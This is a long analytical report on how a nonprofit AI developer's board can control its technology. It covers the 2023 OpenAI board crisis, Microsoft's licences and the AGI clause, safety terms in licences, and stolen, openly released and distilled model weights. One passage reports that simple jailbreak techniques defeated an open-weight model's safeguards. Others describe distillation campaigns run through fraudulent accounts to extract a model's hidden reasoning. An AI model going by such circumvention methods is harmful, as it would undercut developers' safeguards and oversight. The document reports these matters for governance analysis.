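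Microsoft could therefore probably have kept the existing models running for its customers, but to train their successors at the same pace, it needed many of the people it was offering to hire. The $25 billion estimate suggests how much Microsoft thought these people were worth, though part of that value was in keeping them from joining Google or other competitors. Nadella said at the trial that he had made the remarks to reassure customers. They were more accurate about Microsoft's ability to keep Copilot working than about its ability to do research independently.

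### Why the board gave way

The most direct evidence about the directors' reasoning comes from Toner and Sutskever. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors as they considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever said he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that he called his vote "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

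The board members differed in how much they feared the company's collapse. According to Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

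Toner's position makes sense if a collapse would slow down work that the directors considered unsafe. Microsoft's offer undermined that position, because the same team could have continued the work at a company with no nonprofit board. In the previous section's bargaining model, the offer made a mass departure both more likely and worse for the mission. This may explain why even a director who could accept OpenAI's destruction thought the offer mattered so much.

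The directors also won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman returned without one and faced an investigation. The board therefore lost less by giving way on these terms than it would have by meeting the letter's demands in full.

One possible motive for the employees to sign was money. They were waiting to sell some of their shares, and a collapse would have put that sale at risk. Thrive Capital, the investment firm arranging the purchase, also led the investors trying to bring Altman back. But the sale gave staff more reason to save OpenAI, where their shares would keep their value, than to leave it. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, said he had not worried about losing his equity when he changed sides.

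Many employees were also loyal to Altman. Hundreds posted hearts online to support him, and the first promises to resign apparently came before Microsoft's public offer. Altman and Brockman encouraged this loyalty. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of the two men calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." But people could sign the letter without trusting Altman. Murati put her name first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against him.

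Campbell had a different reason for signing. She told the jury she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart. Her signature still added to the threat to join Microsoft. Employees who cared about the mission could therefore end up pressing the board in the same direction as those who cared about their shares.

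The board's silence probably united these groups. Employees who had doubts about Altman had no official account of his conduct to weigh against their fear that the company would collapse. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation either, and called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city". Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that he badly underestimated the risk.

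Money, loyalty and poor communication explain why so many employees signed, and therefore why the threat to leave was so large. But unhappy employees with nowhere else to go could have complained for months without forcing the directors to reverse their decision. The threat to leave is therefore the best explanation of why the board gave way within five days.

### Would the staff have moved?

Brockman, Pachocki and several other researchers had already resigned on the first day, without a public offer from Microsoft or any assurance that Altman would return. Microsoft had prepared a subsidiary and estimated the cost of hiring everyone at OpenAI. Other employers were also recruiting, so an employee who disliked Microsoft could still have left OpenAI.

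It is much less likely that all 747 signatories would have moved to Microsoft. Campbell, for one, clearly hoped nobody would have to go. Even Altman and Nadella did not present the plan as their first choice. Altman testified that he would have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft but returned to OpenAI because he cared about its mission and people. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", though he thought it better than seeing them join a competitor.

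The employees did not carry out the exact threat in their letter either, which was to leave unless every current director resigned. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and there was no mass departure. Most signatories were evidently willing to settle for Altman's return and a largely new board.

Later figures show that the signatories were attached to OpenAI, at least with Altman in charge. By September 2024 only 41 of 702 listed signatories, about 6 per cent, had left, according to an analysis of public employment data that Sherwood News reported. Such data misses departures by people who have not updated their profiles. It also cannot show what the signatories would have done under Shear, because they got most of what they had asked for.

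Losing only part of its staff might still have crippled OpenAI. If 200 people had left, including most of the senior researchers, the remaining 570 might have struggled to train the next model, and some of them would then have had more reason to leave too. The threat to leave could therefore put pressure on the directors even if they doubted that 97 per cent of the staff would go, as long as they thought enough of the hardest people to replace would.

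### What the board could have done differently

The directors could have prepared much better with the same legal powers. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed, that the board was inexperienced and that it had received "legal advice that wasn't very good". His memo named several people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He had not checked some of Murati's accounts with the other people involved, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". An outside law firm could have investigated before the dismissal instead of afterwards.

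The directors' greatest mistake may have been to rely on Murati without first making sure that she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. According to Field, Toner added that Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". But the directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare. If she had refused beforehand to support them publicly, they could have chosen another interim leader or delayed the dismissal. They could also have sounded out a few senior researchers, since Pachocki's resignation on the first day showed others that leaving was a real option.

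A fuller explanation would also have helped. The board could have published a summary of its concerns, including the incidents in which it believed Altman had misled directors, and answered employees' questions on the day of the dismissal. It would have had to protect its sources and avoid accusations it could not prove. Some employees would still have sided with Altman, but others might have waited for more evidence before signing.

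The directors moved so quickly mainly to keep their plans secret. They believed Altman would interfere if he found out, and a longer investigation would have made a leak more likely. They could have reduced this risk by putting him on paid leave while a law firm investigated. Paid leave would have been easier to reverse than a dismissal and would have given employees less reason to decide immediately whether to resign. The directors could also have waited until the share sale was over, so that fewer people had money at stake that week. However, employees with cash from the sale might have found it easier to resign.

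Nadella thought a director should have contacted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before the dismissal. A conversation beforehand might have persuaded him to wait for an investigation before offering anyone a job. It might equally have given Microsoft time to warn Altman or prepare a better offer. The board could not stop Microsoft from hiring people who resigned, and Microsoft already ran the computers they would have used to continue their work.

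## Licences that let a partner carry on alone

Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could probably have kept its AI products running in November 2023 even if OpenAI had collapsed. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Nadella told the jury the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to the technology but no operational control over OpenAI. That is a fair account of the legal position, but a partner that can run and improve a model by itself needs less control. If the developer's board blocks the next model, the partner can still sell the current one and perhaps build its own successor.

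### What the partner needs from the contract

A licence to run a model is enough for the partner to keep existing products working. To build a successor, the partner may also need permission to modify the model, train it further or use its outputs to train another one.

The partner must also have the model's weights, the inference code that runs the model and the fine-tuning code that adapts it to particular tasks. Most business customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to servers running the model. They never hold the weights, so the developer can cut them off at once. A partner with a copy of the weights in its own data centres can continue until a court orders it to stop. Developers don't write down all their know-how, so a partner that wants to train a successor may gain more from placing engineers among the developer's staff than from a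 right to its documents.

An exclusive licence bars the developer from giving the same rights to anyone else. Exclusivity makes the developer more dependent on the partner, because the developer cannot turn to another distributor, but it doesn't help the partner carry on alone.

When a licence expires, the partner may have to stop using the technology, or it may only stop receiving new models and keep those it already has. Termination clauses list the events that end the licence early, such as missed payments. A partner has little security if the developer can cancel at will. But if only a serious breach ends the licence, a developer's board that dislikes the partner's plans cannot cancel it. A change-of-control clause applies when someone buys either company. It might, for example, let the developer cancel if a competitor acquires the partner.

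American bankruptcy law also protects licensees when a developer goes bankrupt. A bankrupt company can normally reject a burdensome contract, so that it stops performing and owes damages instead. In 1985 an appeals court held that a bankrupt licensor could use this power to end a licensee's right to use a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt developer rejects a licence, the licensee can now keep its rights to patents, copyrights and trade secrets, as they stood when the bankruptcy began, for the rest of the licence's term. It can also enforce exclusivity and demand any copies that the contract promised. In return it must keep paying royalties, without deducting its losses from them.

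The licensee cannot make the bankrupt developer provide updates or train new models. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, since no human writes them. Trade secret law probably covers weights that a developer keeps confidential. If OpenAI had gone bankrupt in 2023, Microsoft could probably have kept the technology it already had, but section 365(n) would not have given it OpenAI's researchers.

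### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2023

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, when it put in $1 billion and received a commercial licence and an option to invest another $1 billion. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

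The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft an effective veto over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, as GeekWire found in the court filings. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a text in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" but could still release its work itself. Lawyers often call this a sole licence, because the owner keeps the right to use its own technology but cannot license it to others.

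Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, and the companies kept this deal private until January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion. Nadella testified about the three deals largely as a package, so it is hard to tell which rights Microsoft gained in 2021. By 2023 it had an exclusive licence to commercialise OpenAI's technology, with the same exception for OpenAI itself. It also had access to OpenAI's know-how and the right to embed 20 full-time employees there. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft will in future be entitled to embed one employee for every ten at OpenAI, which would be 77 based on OpenAI's November 2023 staff of 770.

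In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) described its rights to OpenAI's models and infrastructure as part of a contract that ran through 2030. Commentators in 2023 had called the licence perpetual. Both could be right if Microsoft could keep using, after 2030, whatever it had received by then.

### What the AGI clause let the board withhold

The one large exception to Microsoft's rights was AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. If the nonprofit's directors had concluded that a new model was AGI, Microsoft could have kept using earlier models but would have had no right to the new one or its successors. The directors could then have decided whether to sell the new model at all, without first having to buy out their largest partner.

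The clause could also influence Microsoft before anyone invoked it. Fortune (2025) described it as possible leverage for OpenAI and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. In this rare case, a board had something that its partner needed and could not get by hiring staff or switching off servers.

But the clause did not help the board in November 2023, because the models Microsoft already had were not AGI. It was also poorly suited to controlling dangerous technology. A model might be very good at hacking long before it outperforms people at most work, and the clause would not let the board withhold such a model.

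The definition became still less useful when the companies tied it to money. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, according to documents OpenAI had given its investors, the 2023 agreement recognised AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI did not then expect even an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, and the contract ended in 2030.

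If OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion first, the clause would almost certainly have expired unused. If its systems only had to be capable of earning that much, the board could have relied on a forecast, which Microsoft could have challenged in court. Either way, directors worried about safety would have had to argue about future profits.

The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would free it from obligations to Microsoft. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether a declaration was a sincere judgement about the technology or an attempt to escape the contract.

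### The 2025 agreement

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting it by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but that its approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to complete the conversion and receive the investment.

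Microsoft gave its consent in the agreement of October 2025, which also greatly weakened the AGI clause. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. We can reasonably infer that Microsoft obtained these rights in exchange for its consent, because the companies settled everything in one negotiation.

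Accounts differ on when Microsoft gained its post-AGI rights, but the evidence for this 2025 agreement is much stronger than the evidence for 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI lists these rights among the terms that had changed and says the licence "now includes" post-AGI models. Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony also dates them to the 2025 restructuring. GeekWire reported that under the earlier terms, a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The evidence for 2023 comes from a source who, according to The Decoder, told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

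These are all descriptions of the 2023 contract, and the contract itself could still contain some narrower right to post-AGI technology. The $100 billion test may explain the conflicting report, because if OpenAI was unlikely to pass it before 2030, Microsoft could expect to receive nearly everything OpenAI developed until then.

With the expert panel in place, OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, so the panel could block a declaration but apparently could not make one. This protected Microsoft from a self-interested declaration and would have made a genuine one more believable. But the decision now mattered much less, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products either way.

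The agreement still limited how long Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Those rights would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The definition excluded weights, model architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code, so Microsoft would keep its rights to them for longer. After its research rights ended, Microsoft could still run and adapt OpenAI's models but would have to rely more on its own methods to train successors.

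Research also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but if OpenAI kept that model for its own researchers, Microsoft might still have rights to it as research. The published summary of the agreement does not specify whether the committee's decision would stop Microsoft from using the model in its own products.

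### The end of the AGI trigger in April 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes personally, according to the same article.

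| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

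Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology journalist Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead. They are probably right, although the phrase applies only to the payments and the announcement leaves open what happened to the research rights. AGI had already stopped affecting the rights to models and products in October 2025, so the April agreement mainly removed its effect on payments and exclusivity.

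OpenAI lost its last publicly known way to change the terms with its main partner based on a finding about its technology. Fixed dates replaced it, and they will apply however capable or dangerous the models become before then. The clause's history also shows that companies can easily remove a safeguard that exists only in a commercial contract. OpenAI's charter still states the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but the contractual term that supported that mission lasted less than seven years.

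In return, OpenAI can now license its technology to other companies and sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would therefore find it harder than in 2023 to paralyse OpenAI by withdrawing its support. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, says Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI by working with Anthropic.

OpenAI's directors no longer have a financial reason to call a model AGI, and Microsoft no longer has one to deny it, except perhaps where research rights are at stake. But if OpenAI uses non-exclusive licences to give its weights to several partners, so that it doesn't depend on one, each of them may be able to continue without OpenAI. The board would then have to persuade several companies, instead of just Microsoft, to stop using a model it considered unsafe.

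### The licensee's case for continuity

Microsoft had good reasons to want a licence that would survive a crisis at OpenAI. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, and called the decision a "one-way door", meaning Microsoft could not easily reverse it. He had written in 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with much of the power and profit in that market.

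A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, GeekWire reported, though Nadella pointed out that the return could just as easily have been zero. Without a secure licence, Microsoft might have invested less or demanded more control, and OpenAI would have had to find the money elsewhere. Altman had told Musk in 2020 that Microsoft seemed the best source of the billions OpenAI needed "with the least compromise".

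Customers need continuity too. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around an AI assistant cannot replace it over a weekend if the AI company's directors fall out with their chief executive. Most board disputes have nothing to do with whether an existing product is dangerous, so there is little reason to let them disrupt customers.

This argument supports a narrower licence than the one Microsoft received. Customers need existing models to keep working, with security fixes, long enough to find a replacement, and their supplier can provide that without having the methods for building a more powerful successor. Software companies often meet this need through escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it to customers if the supplier fails. A developer could deposit model weights in the same way, on terms that release them if it goes bankrupt but not if a safety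 committee halts the model.

Investors have a stronger claim to know-how, because they pay for the research and lose most of its value if the team breaks up. A few years' use of GPT-4 would not have protected Microsoft's position as a leading AI company. A board that wants to limit its partner to running existing models will probably have to accept less money or find more investors.

### Can a licence carry safety conditions?

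Many licences already restrict how the licensee uses a model. Developers' usage policies forbid API customers to use models for purposes such as building weapons, and some public licences for downloadable models contain similar rules. A developer can enforce such rules fairly easily on customers who use its servers, because it can monitor their requests and close their accounts, but it has much less power over a partner that runs the weights itself.

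The Microsoft agreement of October 2025 is an example of safety terms between two large companies. It gave Microsoft rights to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not explain in its summary what these are or who judges them. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would also be subject to compute thresholds, which were far larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. The thresholds may have protected OpenAI's commercial lead as much as public safety, but they show that a licensee will accept limits on what it builds. The April 2026 announcement mentions neither the guardrails nor the thresholds.

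OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint safety board to review new models before deployment. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it. A right to review a model is of limited use if the partner already has the files and can start using it without telling anyone.

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI requires the Foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the Foundation's safety committee an effective right of approval. But this contract is between two parts of the same group and does not by itself bind Microsoft.

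A licence could bar the partner from deploying any model that the committee has halted, and require it to share test results and allow inspections. The partner would reasonably fear that the developer might invent a safety problem to renegotiate the price. The companies could therefore let an independent panel review each halt within a month, while products based on earlier models kept running. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were willing to let a panel of outside experts decide whether a model was AGI, a question worth billions of dollars. A panel that judged whether a model was safe to deploy would have been more useful to the nonprofit.

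The rule's wording would affect how well a court could enforce it. American copyright law distinguishes between a condition, which limits the permission itself, and a promise that the licensee makes in return for that permission. A licensee that breaks a condition may be infringing copyright, and a court can order it to stop, whereas breaking a promise usually leads to damages, which a company of Microsoft's size could afford. Because copyright may not cover weights, the contract should also specify that the developer can seek a court order.

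Such conditions would make a mass departure less damaging, but they would not cover a new model that the departing staff trained from scratch. Someone would also have to enforce them. A developer that has lost most of its staff, or depends on the partner for computing power, may be unwilling to sue it, and a bankruptcy trustee might waive the restrictions in return for money to pay creditors. The Foundation could act more easily if the licence gave it a separate right to enforce the safety terms and required its consent to any change in them.

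## Copied, stolen and openly released model weights

Microsoft holds OpenAI's model weights under a contract, so OpenAI knows who has the copy and can sue if Microsoft breaks the terms. Weights can also reach people who have agreed to no terms, if a thief takes the files or the developer publishes them. A competitor can also train a model to imitate the original without obtaining the files. The developer's board has the same legal powers in each case, but its practical control varies greatly.

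### What is in the file

To run large models, developers often store each weight, or parameter, in one byte instead of two, which halves the size of the file. One trillion weights then fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a line that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they would take 40 minutes to transfer.

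Model weights cannot run without inference software, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software, although tiny differences sometimes stop a model from working properly. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent AI chips, so a thief could run it for a few users without a data centre.

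Serving the public takes far more compute. Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). The weights file also lacks the training code, training data and know-how that its holder would need to build a successor.

### Theft

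After a theft, a board can withdraw the model from sale, but the thief's copy keeps working. The developer cannot correct flaws in that copy or see how people use it. A regulator can prosecute the thief and order local companies not to host the model, if it can identify them, but these measures do little against a foreign intelligence service.

Developers therefore rely mainly on prevention. They limit how many people and machines can read the weights, encrypt the files, record each access and restrict how much data can leave the servers. At 10 million bits per second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice. Customers' answers are mostly text and need much less capacity. A board can order these limits well before any dispute with its staff, and they will still work while people are resigning. The limits also slow down researchers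 who use the weights every day, so those researchers are likely to complain.

Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little a developer can do once a copy is public. The company had shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up because the copies kept spreading and people had begun to contest the requests.

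### Open release

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer's board can keep the next model private, but it cannot recall one it has released, even if someone later discovers a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can carry out sophisticated hacking by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a separate evaluation of the previous version, GLM-5.2, had a similar result. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks,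 according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The case for open release is still substantial. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) credits open models with helping competition, science and the spread of the technology. He thought in April 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced ones probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. Users can modify an open model to suit their needs, and it often costs them much less than a closed one. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find weaknesses in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Customers who run an open model on their own machines can also keep using it if a boardroom dispute disrupts the developer.

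Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Krywko reported that in July 2026 Ball called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would lose a lot of business in such a world, though Ball had always treated the most advanced models separately from open models in general.

Open release also helps a company such as Moonshot get around its shortage of compute, because other firms can host the model on their own chips. Moonshot gives up control of the copies but reaches many more users.

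### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same by sending a model millions of questions and training on the answers. The resulting model behaves similarly to the original on the tasks those questions covered, though the competitor never gets the original's weights. The new model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

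Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary busy customer's. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation, listing six companies and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy.

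That description may overstate how much distillation explains. The agencies counted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, while leading developers train on trillions. Distilled text is probably far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, but it cannot replace the rest of the training data. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 38 days after Fable 5 came out, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training.

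The developer's board keeps more control when a competitor distills its model than when one steals the weights, because the distiller depends on continued access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning by manipulating the model through ordinary use, without breaking into any database. The developer can respond by closing accounts or hiding more of the model's reasoning. The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, although an honest customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it.

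These defences seem to work fairly well. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. At those rates, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would get between 160,000 and 1.6 million. A board can also protect a model completely from outside distillers by not offering it to the public, though someone could still steal the weights.

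### Copyright and trade secrets

American copyright protects original works by human authors. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fail this test because an automated process produces them. Even if a court found a human author, it might treat weights as purely functional, like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures. A developer could instead claim the weights as a database of its training material. This would be awkward for companies that have told courts their models rarely store the books and articles they learned from.

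Developers can reply that engineers select the data, design the model and adjust its training many times. A photographer also leaves much of the work to a machine and still owns the copyright in the picture, and Congress protects computer programs even though they are functional. But a photographer can see and choose the final image, while no engineer chooses or could predict a trillion individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley probably have the better argument, but courts have not settled the question.

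Trade secret law is a better fit for closed models than copyright because it doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue the thief and any company that uses the information knowing it was stolen. Sharing the weights with a cloud provider or licensee does not end the protection if the recipient must keep them confidential. Developers also use trade secret law against departing employees who take files.

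Trade secret protection ends once the secret becomes generally known, even if a thief published it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many people had already posted it that it was probably no longer secret. The person who first leaks a model's weights may still owe damages, but if the developer waits months to act, everyone else may be able to use them freely. A developer that releases weights openly gives up the secret immediately.

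Distillation is a harder case because the law lets people discover a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and a distiller could argue that it did that. Using fraudulent accounts weakens this defence. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a free website could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An American developer that won such a case against a company in China might still struggle to collect any money or stop the model's use there.

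### Do public licences bind anyone?

Some public licences have forbidden competition as well as harmful uses. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model to improve any other large language model, but Meta dropped this rule with Llama 3.1.

Henderson and Lemley think many of these terms are weak. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise be infringement. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission, so a developer cannot sue them for infringement when they ignore the licence's conditions.

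The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from an unofficial website may never have accepted any terms. If a customer posts a model's answers online, a competitor can train on them without having promised anything. Even if a user did agree, some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows. Contract terms that forbid building competing models may also conflict with antitrust law.

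Developers' behaviour supports this view. People have used open image models to make sexual images of real people without consent, which the models' licences almost always forbid. Yet in 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce its licence.

American courts disagree about whether a company can enforce a contract that restricts the use of material in which it holds no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect them. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics because federal copyright law overrode it. A developer's chances of enforcing a licence on its model weights may therefore depend on where it sues.

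Licence terms can also influence large companies even when nobody enforces them, because company lawyers are reluctant to approve a product that openly breaks a licence. A contract that two companies negotiate directly is stronger, since both have clearly agreed to it. Such terms and contracts help a developer with a known partner or a cautious corporate user, but not much with an anonymous downloader, who is often the person a safety-minded board worries about most.

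Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly. They worry that private terms restrict competition and discourage honest research, although they accept that weak licences give developers fewer ways to prevent misuse. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with private licence terms. Developers must require licensees to preserve hidden labels in AI-generated content, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled them. The Act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, and that duty does not depend on who owns a copyright.

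### How far behind are open models?

A company's control over its own weights matters less if people can download something nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index of AI capabilities. It counts each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

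The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models on a cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

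Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka's estimate of three months may therefore understate the gap in everyday use. He also points out that the closed developers may have had stronger private models before they released anything. Even so, all these estimates are under a year.

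A board that restricts one company's model therefore mostly delays public access to similar abilities. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and GLM-5.3 offered comparable abilities to everyone about five months later. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such restrictions no longer mattered much. But the delay was useful because defenders had a specific task to do. The organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during those months, according to Fasano and colleagues.

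If open models are six months behind and a board withholds its most advanced model for a year, the decision may keep a dangerous ability from the public for the first six months. After that, the company loses customers by withholding the model, and the public gets much less protection. The protection could end sooner if another closed developer releases a similar model, or last longer because competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use. A regulator has the same problem if its rules cover only companies in one country.

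Open weights also make it easier for staff to leave. A research team that resigned in December 2026 could download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day and would mainly need an employer with enough compute. The team would still lose access to its old company's unreleased models, which may be well ahead of anything the public can use.

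## Hiring a start-up's team and licensing its technology

Researchers who resign usually have to leave their employer's weights and code behind. A large company can get around this by paying the start-up they work for. In an acqui-hire, which lawyers often call a reverse acqui-hire, the large company hires the start-up's key staff and usually licenses its technology, without buying the start-up. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, in March 2024, four months after it had prepared to take in OpenAI's staff. It hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024).

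After an acqui-hire, the start-up still exists with the same charter, and its board has the same legal powers but may have little left to govern.

### How the deal works

The most detailed public account of an acqui-hire is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

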